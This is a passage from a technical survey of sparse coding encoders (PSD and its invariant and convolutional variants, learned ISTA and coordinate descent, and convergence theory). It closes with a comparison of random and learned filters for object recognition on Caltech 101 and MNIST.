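The sum runs over the units j in the pool, and the fixed weights wⱼ are largest at its centre. For an input x, the training objective is

‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ vᵢ + α‖z − F(x)‖²

Only the sparsity term differs from the original PSD objective. If every pool contained one unit, each pooled value would be that unit's absolute value, and the method would be the same as PSD.

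The penalty is smaller when the active units share a few pools than when they are spread over many. If we ignore the factors wⱼ, two units that each have a weight of 1 add 2 to the penalty if they are in separate pools, but only √2, or about 1.41, if they share one. Training can therefore lower the objective by giving the units in a pool atoms that are useful for the same inputs. Similar atoms are useful for the same inputs because an edge that falls between two of them is easiest to reconstruct with both.

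The group's main example has 400 atoms on a 20×20 grid, with pools of 6×6 units that overlap by four units. Most of the atoms are edge detectors. Because each unit belongs to nine pools, the atoms' positions, orientations and scales change gradually across the grid.

The pooled penalty also weakens explaining away. In ordinary sparse coding, raising any weight from zero adds to the penalty at the full rate λ. With the pooled penalty, if another unit in the pool is already active, the first small increase adds almost nothing. The table shows the effect for the two atoms from the earlier example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), when they share a pool. It uses λ = 0.1, a factor of ½ on the reconstruction error and no prediction term.

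| Input of length 1 | Code with the ordinary penalty | Code with the pooled penalty | Pooled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the first atom | (0.9, 0) | (0.77, 0.16) | 0.79 |
| Halfway between the atoms | (0.47, 0.47) | (0.49, 0.49) | 0.69 |
| Equal to the second atom | (0, 0.9) | (0.16, 0.77) | 0.79 |

As the input turns from one atom to the other, each weight in the pooled-penalty code changes almost fivefold, but the pooled value varies by only about 13%. The classifier therefore receives the pooled values instead of the weights.

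The encoder has the same form as in PSD. It learns to predict the individual weights, and the program then computes the pooled values from these predictions. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tried several thresholding nonlinearities in place of the hyperbolic tangent and found similar performance.

They did not measure the encoder's accuracy. A one-pass encoder tends to divide weight wrongly between similar atoms, and pooling may hide some of these errors because similar atoms now share pools. The prediction term still penalizes the errors in full, so the encoder uses some of its limited capacity to make a distinction that pooling mostly discards.

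### Comparison with SIFT

The group compared invariant PSD with SIFT, David Lowe's hand-designed descriptor, which summarizes the edge directions in a patch as 128 numbers. To match SIFT's size, they pooled 512 units into 128 values.

They first shifted 100 natural patches of 16×16 pixels by up to 16 pixels and measured how much each descriptor changed. SIFT changed less for small shifts, but invariant PSD changed less overall. The pattern was similar when they also rotated the patches by 25 degrees. A version with one unit per pool, which amounts to PSD, was "fairly unstable" compared with both. The smooth encoder had made PSD's codes much steadier between video frames than exact codes, but evidently not tolerant of larger shifts.

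The recognition tests used SIFT without its built-in rotation invariance. With rotation invariance, SIFT's accuracy on Caltech 101 fell from 51.2% to 45.2%. The spatial pyramid in the table is a classifier that compares features region by region at several scales.

| Test | Invariant PSD | SIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 accuracy, linear classifier | 50.9% | 51.2% |
| Caltech 101 accuracy, spatial pyramid, 34×34 positions | 59.6% | 65% |
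| Caltech 101 accuracy, spatial pyramid, 120×120 positions | 65.5% | not reported |
| Tiny Images accuracy, five kinds of animal | 54% | 53% |
| MNIST error rate, linear classifier | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues conclude that their features are comparable to SIFT on tasks that suit SIFT and better on others, such as MNIST and the very small photographs of Tiny Images. The MNIST result, 50 fewer errors on 10,000 digits, supports the claim of better performance, but the Tiny Images difference of two out of 200 test images is too small to support it.

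With the spatial pyramid, invariant PSD matched SIFT only when it used more than twelve times as many positions. Each descriptor took about 4 milliseconds to compute, so computing them at 120×120 positions would take about a minute per image.

It is also unclear whether the pooled penalty helped recognition, because the group reported no recognition score for the same system with one unit per pool. Plain PSD had reached 53% on Caltech 101 in 2008, slightly above the pooled system's 50.9%, but the two systems processed their features differently.

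### Convolutional PSD

Invariant PSD still learned from separate patches, so it did not stop neighbouring patches from repeating information. Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition*, instead found one code for a large image window. In this method, convolutional PSD, an atom Dᵢ is a small image that can appear at any position. Its weights form a map zᵢ, with one weight for each position. The convolution Dᵢ ∗ zᵢ places a copy of the atom at every position, multiplies it by the weight there and adds up the copies. In Kavukcuoglu's thesis, the objective is

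½‖x − Σᵢ Dᵢ ∗ zᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖₁ + α Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − F(x)ᵢ‖²

All the atoms now contribute to one reconstruction, so atoms at neighbouring positions compete to reconstruct the same pixels. Once one copy of an edge detector has reconstructed an edge, the sparsity penalty suppresses the copies beside it. Explaining away therefore happens between positions as well as between different atoms.

This competition also leads to more varied atoms. A patch-trained dictionary uses many atoms for the same edge at different places, but a convolutional dictionary needs only one atom for that edge because the map supplies its position. The other atoms can represent other structures. After training on the Berkeley photographs, the group's 128 atoms included corners, crosses, gratings and spots with a contrasting surround. The edge detectors among them also covered the range of orientations more evenly than those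 learned from patches.

Boureau (2012), in *Learning Hierarchical Feature Extractors For Image Recognition*, measured the dictionary's redundancy by the angles between pairs of atoms. With convolutional training, the smallest angle was 40 degrees, a cosine similarity of 0.77, which is slightly less overlap than in the two-atom example. These angles do not measure how much the codes at neighbouring positions repeat, because an atom can overlap far more with its own copy one pixel away than with any other atom.

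### Finding the code of a whole image

With 64 atoms, an image has almost 64 weights per pixel, so the search is much larger than for a patch. Any sparse coding algorithm could find the code if the convolutions were written as one matrix product, but the matrix would grow with the image. Kavukcuoglu adapted coordinate descent to avoid needing such a large matrix.

His program first computes the overlap between every two atoms at every relative shift. There are 17×17 shifts for 9×9 atoms, so 64 atoms need a table of about 1.2 million numbers, whatever the size of the image. As in ordinary coordinate descent, the search repeatedly changes whichever weight is furthest from its best value, but it chooses among all atoms at all positions. After each change, it uses the table to update the best values for every overlapping atom.

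An interior pixel can receive contributions from 81 copies of each atom, but a corner pixel can receive them from only one, so weights near the edge of the image can grow too large. To prevent this, the program reduces or removes the effect of the reconstruction error there.

The algorithm in the thesis contains no prediction term and does not start from the encoder's output. If the group used it in that form, the search gave exact codes and the encoder had no influence on the dictionary, as in PSD with α = 0. But the thesis also defines the best code as the minimum of the full objective, so it is unclear which version the group ran. They trained another system with gradient descent and the old hyperbolic tangent encoder, which took much longer.

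### Encoders with a flatter response around zero

For the coordinate descent system, the group replaced the hyperbolic tangent, which rarely gives outputs near zero, with a smooth shrinkage function. If s is the response of a filter at one position, the encoder's output is

sign(s) × [(1/β) log(exp(βb) + exp(β|s|) − 1) − b]

For large responses, this is close to subtracting b from the absolute value and restoring the sign, as ordinary shrinkage does. The parameter β controls how sharply the curve bends near the threshold b. With b = 1 and β = 3, responses of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.05, 0.22 and 1.02, while ordinary shrinkage gives 0, 0 and 1. Training sets a separate β and b for each filter.

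Ordinary shrinkage would produce exact zeros, but it is flat below its threshold, so a filter with a small response would receive no training signal. The smooth version has a slope of exp(−βb) at zero. When b is 1, this slope is about 0.05 for β = 3 but only about 0.00005 for β = 10, so raising β to sharpen the bend largely removes the advantage.

*Emergence of Complex-Like Cells in a Temporal Product Network* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) describes a network that learns from video, using one code for content, which stays constant over several frames, and another for location, which can change. Gregor and LeCun flattened the encoder's response around zero by adding two hyperbolic tangents, one shifted left and the other right. They report that this roughly halved the prediction error in a network with as many units as pixels.

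That is the only measured improvement in encoder accuracy among these models, and Gregor and LeCun give no absolute error. Kavukcuoglu writes that the smooth shrinkage encoder approximates sparse codes more closely, but as evidence he plots only the total training loss, which combines the prediction error, the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty.

Both new encoders still process each filter response separately. Their task is harder than the patch encoder's in one respect, because the convolutional search also suppresses atoms at neighbouring positions. An edge that strongly activates a filter at one position usually activates it one pixel away too, and a threshold removes only the weaker responses. The encoders' codes therefore probably contain some of the repetition that the search removes.

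### Recognition with convolutional training

The recognition systems used only the encoder. Each stage took the absolute values of the encoder's output, then applied contrast normalization and average pooling. The table gives accuracy on Caltech 101 with 30 training images per category, the hyperbolic tangent encoder and a logistic regression classifier. In the rows marked "fine-tuned", the group also trained the filters on labelled images.

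| System | Patch-trained PSD | Convolutional PSD |
|---|---|---|
| One stage | 52.2% | 57.1% |
| One stage, fine-tuned | 54.2% | 57.6% |
| Two stages | 63.7% | 65.3% |
| Two stages, fine-tuned | 65.5% | 66.3% |

Convolutional training helped most with one stage and no fine-tuning, where it added five percentage points. Kavukcuoglu suggests that fine-tuning may narrow the gap because it is also convolutional and may remove some redundancy from patch-trained filters. The gain probably comes from better filters rather than more accurate codes, because both systems compute codes in one pass with the same kind of encoder.

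The smooth shrinkage encoder reached 57.3% with one stage, practically the same as the hyperbolic tangent, and 56.4% after fine-tuning. Designing the encoder to give sparser codes made no clear difference to recognition. In later work on convolutional features, Rigamonti also found that enforcing sparsity did not improve classification unless the features were artificially redundant.

With a spatial pyramid classifier, one stage of convolutional PSD reached 65.7% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for SIFT. Two other convolutional methods of the time did slightly better, with 66.4% for one based on restricted Boltzmann machines and 66.9% for deconvolutional networks.

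The group also trained a two-stage network to detect pedestrians in the INRIA dataset. At an average of one false alarm per image, it missed 11.5% of pedestrians, compared with 14.8% when the same network started from random filters. The best competing method missed 8.7%. Kavukcuoglu points out that the leading methods used colour and several image resolutions, while his network was given only small grey-scale images.

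Repeatedly adding the network's worst false alarms to its training examples mattered more than the starting filters. Four rounds of this reduced the miss rate from 23.6% to 11.5%. The group did not test patch-trained filters on this task, so the comparison of starting filters shows a benefit from unsupervised training but does not show whether making it convolutional helped.

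## Learned ISTA: encoders built from a few steps of the search

The convolutional systems changed the shape of the encoder's nonlinearity but still treated each filter response separately. In 2010 Gregor and LeCun called PSD's predictor "very simplistic" and its codes crude approximations. They replaced it with learned ISTA (LISTA), a network with the same structure as a few passes of ISTA, and trained its matrices to predict exact codes.

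### Two weaknesses of the PSD encoder

Gregor and LeCun object that the encoder of Kavukcuoglu and colleagues has great difficulty producing values close to zero, because its hyperbolic tangent is steep there. A large gain makes this worse. With a gain of 9, a unit's output stays below 0.1 only if the filter's response is below about 0.011.

They also object that the encoder computes each unit independently of the others, so it cannot explain away, meaning it cannot suppress one unit because another already accounts for the same part of the input. A better nonlinearity can't fix this, so the two weaknesses need separate remedies.

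To avoid the steepness of the hyperbolic tangent, they replaced it with the shrinkage function and trained a threshold for each unit. Shrinkage gives the exact code when the input and the code are both single numbers. Because shrinkage is flat below the threshold, they also tried the sum of two shifted hyperbolic tangents, and functions whose entire shape was learned. The learned functions closely resembled shrinkage with slightly rounded corners and predicted codes only slightly better, so the group used plain shrinkage in the remaining experiments.

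### Unrolling ISTA

ISTA repeats the update z ← h(Wx + Sz), where h is the shrinkage function. The matrix W = Dᵀ/L contains the filters, and S = I − DᵀD/L contains the inhibition between atoms. LISTA fixes the number of inhibition steps in advance. For an input x, the encoder does the following:

1. It computes the filter responses b = Wx.
2. It sets the code z to h(b).
3. It replaces z with h(b + Sz), and repeats this T times.

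With T = 0, this is a one-pass encoder with shrinkage. Each inhibition step adjusts a unit's response according to which other units are active, which allows some explaining away.

The earlier two-atom example shows what a single step does. The input equals the first atom, the atoms have an inner product of 0.8, and the exact code is (0.9, 0). With L = 1, S = I − DᵀD has zeros on its diagonal and −0.8 elsewhere. The one-pass code is (0.9, 0.7). The inhibition step subtracts 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 from the first atom's response of 1 and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 from the second's response of 0.8, leaving 0.44 and 0.08. Shrinkage by 0.1 then gives (0.34, 0). The second coefficient is now correctly zero, but the first is too small because the second unit was still active when it inhibited the first.

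Another step with the same matrix gives (0.9, 0.43), and the code keeps oscillating until it reaches (0.9, 0) at the twelfth step. If S instead had 1.54 on its diagonal and −1.98 elsewhere, one step would turn (0.9, 0.7) into exactly (0.9, 0), and by symmetry it would also give the exact code for an input equal to the second atom. These values are chosen only to make a single step give the right code for these two inputs, and they no longer equal the overlaps between the atoms.

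Gregor and LeCun find values for W, S and the thresholds by training. The program runs the encoder on a patch, compares the output with the exact code, and backpropagates the squared error through the steps to update them. The steps share one S, so its update sums the contributions from every step. The encoder is also differentiable with respect to its input almost everywhere, so it can serve as one stage of a larger network trained on labelled data.

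### A fixed dictionary

Gregor and LeCun train the dictionary and the encoder separately, whereas PSD trains them together. They first learn the dictionary by ordinary sparse coding, then keep it fixed and train the encoder to predict exact codes computed by coordinate descent. In PSD's terms, this is the case α = 0 with a more capable encoder.

The encoder's mistakes therefore cannot affect the atoms or the target codes, and the prediction error measures only the amortization gap. But the atoms cannot adapt to make the codes easier to predict, and the program still has to run a full search for every training patch.

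The new encoder could also be trained jointly with a dictionary. LeCun's lecture slides from July 2010 list it as the "sophisticated" encoder for PSD, beside the "simple" one with a hyperbolic tangent. The learned ISTA paper has no results for a jointly trained version, so it doesn't show whether joint training still matters once the encoder can explain away.

### Gains from shrinkage and from inhibition

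The prediction tests used 10×10 patches from the Berkeley photographs, with each patch's mean removed and its variance normalized. There were two dictionaries, one with 100 atoms, as many as the pixels in a patch, and one with 400. The table gives the squared distance between predicted and exact codes, so lower is better.

| Method | 100 atoms | 400 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic tangent with gains | 8.6 | 10.7 |
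| Two shifted hyperbolic tangents | 3.33 | 4.62 |
| Shrinkage | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| LISTA, 1 step | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| LISTA, 3 steps | 0.98 | 2.12 |
| LISTA, 7 steps | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| FISTA stopped after 1 iteration | 21 | 22 |

Replacing the hyperbolic tangent with shrinkage divided the error by 2.6 for 100 atoms and by 2.2 for 400. Adding one inhibition step roughly halved the remaining error. Seven steps divided the shrinkage encoder's error by 6.3 for 100 atoms but only by 3.0 for 400. The larger dictionary has more overlap to resolve, and its error after seven steps was three times that of the smaller one. Gregor and LeCun didn't test inhibition with the hyperbolic tangent, so we can't tell whether the two gains are independent.

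These are squared errors, whereas the 2008 results were in decibels. The paper doesn't give the average size of the exact codes, but the last row allows a rough conversion. FISTA's first iteration is an ordinary ISTA pass, which never moves the code further from the exact one. A code of all zeros, whose error equals the squared size of the exact code, must therefore have an average error of at least 21 or 22. The hyperbolic tangent encoder's error was thus at most 41% of the squared size of the codes for 100 atoms and 49% for 400, and seven-step LISTA's was at most 2.5% and 7.4%. In 2008, with different patches and settings, the PSD encoder missed about half the variance.

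To match LISTA with one step, FISTA needed 18 iterations for 100 atoms and 35 for 400. Gregor and LeCun call this a roughly 20-fold speed-up, measured in iterations. For 400 atoms, multiplying by S takes 160,000 multiplications, twice as many as one FISTA iteration. In total, LISTA with one step takes 200,000 multiplications and FISTA takes 2.8 million, or 14 times as many.

However, inhibition takes much more computation than a one-pass encoder. For 400 atoms, seven steps bring the total to 1.16 million multiplications, 29 times as many as Wx alone. Skipping zero weights in the code avoids some of these multiplications, and so does removing entries of S. In a one-step encoder, removing about 80% of those entries raised the error only from about 1.6 to about 2.0.

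*Stop Probing, Start Coding*, a 2026 paper, cites these experiments as showing that LISTA matches FISTA's solution quality in 10 to 20 layers. This claim goes beyond the original results, which end at seven steps with clear errors remaining.

### Learned coordinate descent

Coordinate descent changes one weight in the code at a time, so it never has to multiply S by the whole code. Gregor and LeCun also unrolled this algorithm. Their learned coordinate descent starts with b = Wx and a code of zeros, then repeats four operations a fixed number of times.

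1. It applies shrinkage to b to get a proposed value for every weight.
2. It picks the unit whose proposed value differs most from its current one.
3. It multiplies that difference by the unit's column of S and adds the result to b.
4. It sets the chosen weight to its proposed value.

At the end, the encoder applies shrinkage to b once more and returns the result. With no steps, it is the earlier one-pass shrinkage encoder. Training adjusts W, S and the thresholds as in LISTA.

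For 400 atoms, each step takes 400 multiplications and a search for the largest change. Twenty steps add 8,000 multiplications to the 40,000 needed to compute Wx, and they brought the prediction error below 2. LISTA's three full inhibition steps take 480,000 multiplications and left an error of 2.12.

Ordinary coordinate descent took 100 steps to reach the error that the learned version reached in five. In their abstract, Gregor and LeCun claim a tenfold reduction in computation. The saving in multiplications alone is smaller, because both versions start with the same matrix product. With 400 atoms, the learned version needs 42,000 multiplications and the ordinary version 80,000. The individual steps take longer than this count suggests, because computers handle one large matrix product more efficiently than many small operations.

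The learned version lost its advantage when it had many steps. If training started from random matrices, it was less accurate than ordinary coordinate descent. Starting from the original algorithm's matrices largely fixed this, but seemed to make encoders with few steps worse.

### Exact codes win on handwritten digits

In the 2008 experiments on Caltech 101, predicted codes had worked at least as well as exact ones for recognition. Gregor and LeCun repeated the comparison on MNIST. They took 25 overlapping patches of 16×16 pixels from each digit, computed 256 weights for each patch, and gave all the weights to a logistic regression classifier. The table shows time relative to an encoder with no steps.

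| Steps | Time | Prediction error, learned | Test error, learned | Test error, ordinary coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.66% | 2.24% |
| 5 | 1.55 | 0.34 | 1.47% | 1.82% |
| 10 | 2.10 | 0.22 | 1.42% | 1.58% |
| 50 | 5.45 | 0.07 | 1.39% | 1.46% |
| To convergence | 37.25 | – | – | 1.33% |

Exact codes gave the lowest error on the 10,000 test digits, 1.33%, compared with 1.66% for the one-pass encoder. Ten learned steps reached 1.42% in about an eighteenth of the time. Gregor and LeCun treat differences below 0.1 percentage points as insignificant, so the remaining gap may be noise. The gap between ten steps and exact codes was larger when they coded each digit as a whole, with 784 weights. The error was then 2.65% with no steps, 2.32% with ten and 2.15% with exact codes.

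Pooling may explain why exact codes did better on MNIST but not on Caltech 101, because the MNIST classifier received every weight directly. This is only a guess, since the two tests also used different images, dictionaries and encoders.

Lower prediction error did not always mean better recognition, even within the MNIST test. Ordinary coordinate descent stopped after ten steps had a prediction error of 2.75, four times that of the one-pass encoder, but it misclassified slightly fewer test digits, 1.58% against 1.66%. Evidently, stopping a search early produces a different kind of prediction error from using a trained encoder.

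In a variant related to PSD's idea of adapting the dictionary to imperfect codes, the group trained the dictionary using coordinate descent with the same small number of steps as at test time. With ten steps on patches, this raised the test error from 1.58% to 1.99%. On whole digits, it helped with five or ten steps and hurt with 20 or 50. Adapting the dictionary to a poor search was therefore not reliably useful, but PSD differs in that it adapts the dictionary to a trained encoder.

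### One step without any training

Soft-threshold features, which amount to one untrained pass of ISTA, classify images well. In *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, Misha Denil tests whether more passes give better features.

Denil coded 6×6 patches from CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two sets of small photographs, using 1,600 atoms found by k-means. The system pooled the codes over a 2×2 grid and passed them to a linear classifier. One-step codes gave the worst reconstruction but the highest classification accuracy, above that of codes from many iterations of FISTA.

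This does not show that exact codes are worse, because Denil chose λ to maximize accuracy after one step. He points out that the best value after convergence is generally different. Pooling may also have hidden the one-step codes' errors.

His experiments include a one-pass encoder derived from another solver, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). Its filters account for overlap between atoms by multiplying the input by (DᵀD + ρI)⁻¹Dᵀ before shrinkage. This matrix is computed in advance, so encoding takes no longer than with soft-threshold features. A small ρ brings the filters closer to those of the inverse dictionary, which gave the exact code in the two-atom example. ADMM's highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.3%, against 77.5% for FISTA. Lowering ρ from 30 to 1 gave the best reconstruction in the study but worse classification.

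Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues (2025) offer a general reason for such results in *Deep Unfolding*, a tutorial on networks built from optimization algorithms. The objective is usually a substitute for the real task, so stopping before reaching its minimum doesn't necessarily harm performance on that task.

### Why training helps only on familiar inputs

ISTA and FISTA work for any input and any dictionary. Moreau and Bruna (2016) point out that these algorithms are optimal among general methods of their kind, but don't use the structure of a particular problem or the distribution of its inputs. LISTA can be faster because it uses both. Gregor and LeCun want good codes only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training samples.

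The tuned matrix in the two-atom example gives exact codes for inputs equal to either atom. But if the first input becomes twice as bright, one step gives about (1.86, 0.05) instead of (1.9, 0), so the redundant atom is slightly active again. Photographs might change in more complicated ways, and the training objective doesn't limit the error on inputs outside the training set.

The user also can't rely on extra steps to improve the code. Applying the tuned matrix a second time turns the correct code (0.9, 0) into (2.29, −0.88). Gregor and LeCun warn that the encoder may not converge if it runs for more steps than it had in training.

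### When unrolled encoders converge

The 2010 paper gave no convergence rate for LISTA, and the review *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019) lists this among the questions that paper left open. Moreau and Bruna offered an early explanation of the speed-up by rewriting the matrix of overlaps DᵀD in a form easier to handle. According to *Hyperparameter Tuning is All You Need for LISTA* (2021), they proved that their version converges sublinearly, meaning each further layer removes a smaller share of the error. In experiments, their version was about as fast as LISTA.

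Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, proved a stronger result for networks in which every layer has its own matrices. They assume that a true sparse code z* generated the input, x = Dz* plus noise, and ask when the network's output approaches z*. Without noise, if this happens for all sufficiently sparse codes of bounded size, then in the deep layers S must approach I − WD and the thresholds must approach zero. The layer then becomes

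z ← h(z + W(x − Dz))

This is ISTA's update with a trained matrix W in place of Dᵀ/L. Each layer again computes the residual x − Dz, so it makes no correction when the code z is already correct. The tuned matrix in the two-atom example breaks this condition, so a second step ruined the code. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* also presents such conditions as necessary for LISTA to generalize to all sparse codes.

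Chen and colleagues then proved that suitable matrices and thresholds exist. If z* has at most s nonzero weights, none larger than B, and s is small enough, the error after k layers is at most

sB exp(−ck) + Cσ

Here σ bounds the noise, and c and C are positive constants that depend on the dictionary and s. Without noise, the bound falls by a constant factor with every layer, which is called linear convergence.

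The proof gives each filter an inner product of 1 with its own atom and the smallest possible inner products with all the others, the largest of which is μ. Errors in the active weights leak into the other units by at most μ times the total error. Each layer's threshold equals the largest value this leakage could have, so no inactive atom ever switches on. As the errors shrink, the thresholds can shrink too. Without noise, adding up the errors shows that each layer multiplies the bound on the total error by (2s − 1)μ, where s is the number of active atoms. If μ = 0.1, the bound halves at every layer with three active atoms, but with six the factor is 1.1 and the argument no longer guarantees any progress.

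Trained networks can converge even when codes have more active weights than the proof allows. In simulations with 500 random atoms in 250 dimensions, each code had about 50 active weights. No choice of filters can make μ smaller than about 0.045 for a dictionary of that size, so the proof covers at most 11 active weights. Without noise, the trained networks still converged at a roughly linear rate over 16 layers, and their thresholds fell towards zero as predicted. The theorem proves that good parameters exist but not that training will find them, so the simulations are important evidence that it can.

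The result does not apply directly to image patches, because a photograph has no true sparse code. *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) notes that this is why the original LISTA learned from the output of coordinate descent. The choice of target matters because the sparsity penalty, by design, makes exact codes smaller than the true ones. In the two-atom example, the weight that generated the input is 1 and the exact code has 0.9, while a network whose thresholds approach zero gets close to 1.

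Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019), in *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, studied networks that converge to the exact code instead, with layers that multiply the residual by a trained matrix and then apply shrinkage. They proved that if the layers' parameters converge and the output converges to the exact code for all inputs of a standard size, the deep layers must become ordinary ISTA iterations in which only the step size can be learned.

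Trained matrices can speed up the early layers, but they cannot replace the dictionary in the last ones, because a final layer must leave every exact code unchanged. At the exact code, the inner product of each active atom with the residual equals λ or −λ, depending on the sign of the atom's weight. If the layer uses the atoms as filters, this inner product offsets the shrinkage. Other filters could offset it for particular residuals, but the residual varies from input to input, and only a scaled copy of each atom works for all of them.

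These results suggest training far fewer parameters. Ablin and colleagues keep ISTA's matrices and train only one step size per layer. ISTA's usual step size has to be small enough to be safe for all the atoms together, but a code that uses only a few atoms often allows a larger one. With 256 atoms in 64 dimensions, their network reached the lowest objective when the codes were very sparse, while full LISTA did better when the codes used more atoms.

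A learned ISTA network can also be trained on the sparse coding objective, which requires no exact codes. ISTA's own parameters are among the network's possible settings, so the best network with T layers has an average objective no higher than that of T passes of ISTA. This guarantee holds on average over the training distribution and assumes that training finds the best parameters.

Analytic LISTA, or ALISTA, computes a matrix from the dictionary, keeping overlaps small, and trains only a step size and a threshold for each layer. *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* describes ALISTA's convergence as exponential when the targets are true codes. Ablin and colleagues found that ALISTA failed to minimize the sparse coding objective. Their theorem implies this failure because ALISTA's matrix is not a scaled copy of the dictionary.

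### Starting from the encoder and refining

An encoder can also supply the starting point for an ordinary search, as Gregor and LeCun suggested for applications that need accurate codes. ISTA on the sparse coding objective converges from any starting point, so a poor prediction lengthens the search but does not change the objective's final value. In the two-atom example with the doubled input, ISTA with L = 2 needs 28 passes to set the redundant atom's coefficient to zero when it starts from zero, and six when it starts from the tuned encoder's (1.86, 0.05).

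*Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (Fujita, 2026) tested this combination in a model with two layers of codes. The first layer reconstructs an image from 256 weights, and the second reconstructs those weights from 64 others. A LISTA-style encoder predicts both codes, and a few ISTA-style steps then improve them using the full objective. The error is backpropagated through these steps during training, so the encoder learns to produce good starting points rather than to copy exact codes.

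The table shows some of the results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Each encoder stage applies shrinkage once in each layer, so an encoder with one stage involves no inhibition.

| Encoder stages | Refinement passes | Objective on test images | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.499 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.457 | 0.246 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.461 | 0.191 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.474 | 0.129 |
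| 10 | 1 | 5.504 | 0.196 |

One encoder stage followed by refinement consistently beat the same encoder alone on Fashion-MNIST, MNIST and grey-scale CIFAR-10 images. Adding encoder stages was not a reliable substitute for refinement. Fujita explains that the encoder works upwards one layer at a time, while refinement also uses the errors between layers. This explanation applies only to models with several layers. In Gregor and LeCun's single-layer tests, more steps always reduced LISTA's prediction error.

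The differences in the table are under 1% of the objective. Fujita trained each configuration separately, with its own dictionary, so part of any difference may come from the dictionary instead of the search. The first dictionary isn't overcomplete, since it has 256 atoms for 784 pixels, so these results may not carry over to the dictionaries for which explaining away matters most.

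## Object recognition with predicted, random and supervised features

LeCun's group developed its fast encoders mainly for object recognition, so the practical test of a learned or more accurate encoder is whether it improves recognition. The group learned filters from unlabelled images because labelled ones were scarce. LeCun (2009), in *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies*, noted that supervised convolutional networks did poorly on datasets with few labels, such as Caltech 101, which has 30 training images per category. Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009), in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, compared PSD filters with random ones on that dataset and found that the learned filters mattered much less than the fixed operations that followed them.

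### The parts of the system

The figures below come from Kavukcuoglu's thesis, which describes the study. One full stage of the system processes an image in four steps.

1. The PSD encoder applies 64 filters of 9×9 pixels at every position, followed by the hyperbolic tangent and the gains. This gives 64 maps of responses.
2. Rectification takes the absolute value of every response.
3. Contrast normalization computes a weighted mean of the responses in a 9×9 neighbourhood across all the maps and subtracts it. It then divides by the weighted standard deviation of the same neighbourhood, or by a constant if that is larger.
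4. Pooling averages each map over windows of 10×10 positions, which reduces it to 26×26 values.

A second stage repeats these steps with 256 maps, each of which combines 16 randomly chosen maps from the first stage, so it has 4,096 filters. Its output of 4,096 numbers goes to a logistic regression classifier.

Kavukcuoglu describes contrast normalization as a kind of local competition between features, but it is much cruder than explaining away. At each position, it subtracts the same amount from every unit and divides every unit by the same number, so the strongest unit stays the strongest and the adjustment does not depend on how much particular atoms overlap.

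The group either drew the filters at random or learned them with PSD. In some experiments it then kept the filters fixed and trained only the classifier on labelled images. In others it trained the whole system on the labels, which is called fine-tuning.

### Random filters did almost as well

The table gives the accuracy of the two-stage systems on Caltech 101.

| Steps after the filters | Random | PSD | Random, fine-tuned | PSD, fine-tuned |
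|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectification, normalization, average pooling | 62.9% | 63.7% | 64.7% | 65.5% |
| Rectification, average pooling | 33.7% | 46.7% | 59.5% | 60.5% |
| Normalization, max pooling | 37.6% | 56.0% | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Normalization, average pooling | 19.6% | 23.1% | 31.0% | 34.0% |
| Average pooling | 8.8% | 9.1% | 29.7% | 32.0% |

PSD filters beat random ones by 0.8 percentage points in the full system, both with and without fine-tuning. The error margins are up to one point, so this lead may be noise. With a single stage, random filters were slightly ahead, scoring 53.3% against 52.2% without fine-tuning and 54.8% against 54.2% with it.

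PSD made a large difference when the system lacked rectification or normalization and the filters stayed fixed. It added 13 points in the second row and 18 in the third. (The thesis is inconsistent about the third row. The results table lists normalization before max pooling, but in the description of the architectures, max pooling directly follows the filters. Neither version includes rectification.) Fine-tuning reduced both advantages to one point. Good filters can thus make up for missing components, but so can training on labels. When all the components were present, PSD improved the results little.

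The last row shows the traditional convolutional network, which reached 29.7% when trained from random filters. Starting from PSD filters raised this to 32.0%, while adding rectification and normalization raised it to 64.7%. Most of the poor performance that LeCun had associated with scarce labels therefore came from the network's fixed operations, and unsupervised learning was not the main remedy.

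These results also limit how much the accuracy of PSD's codes can have mattered, because random filters, which do not predict sparse codes, came within a percentage point of an encoder trained to predict them. Even the convolutionally trained PSD system of Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reached 65.3% without fine-tuning, only 2.4 points above random filters.

### How a random filter becomes selective

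To see what the random filters detected, the group searched for the input that most activated each unit after pooling. The best inputs were faint, noisy, oriented gratings, much like the best inputs for PSD filters.

Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, proved a version of this result. They considered a unit that applies one filter at every position of a small region, squares the responses and adds them up. Suppose first that the filter wraps around at the region's edges. Any input is a sum of sinusoidal gratings of different frequencies and orientations, and the filter multiplies each grating by a fixed factor. The unit's output is then the sum of the gratings' energies, each multiplied by the square of its factor. For a fixed total input energy, the output is largest when all the energy is in the grating with the largest factor.

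A random filter looks like noise, but it still amplifies one grating more than any other, so pooling its responses makes the output selective for that grating. The output also tolerates shifts, because shifting the grating does not change its energy. Oriented edge detectors have the same two properties.

Real systems don't wrap the filter around the region's edges. Saxe and colleagues proved that, without wrapping, some grating produces an output within 4k³‖f‖²/n of the maximum for a k×k-pixel filter and an n×n region, where ‖f‖ is the filter's Euclidean norm. The output can never exceed k²‖f‖², so this bound is informative only when n is greater than 4k. Their illustration uses 6×6 filters and 20×20 regions, which are too small to meet this condition, although the best inputs they found do look like gratings.

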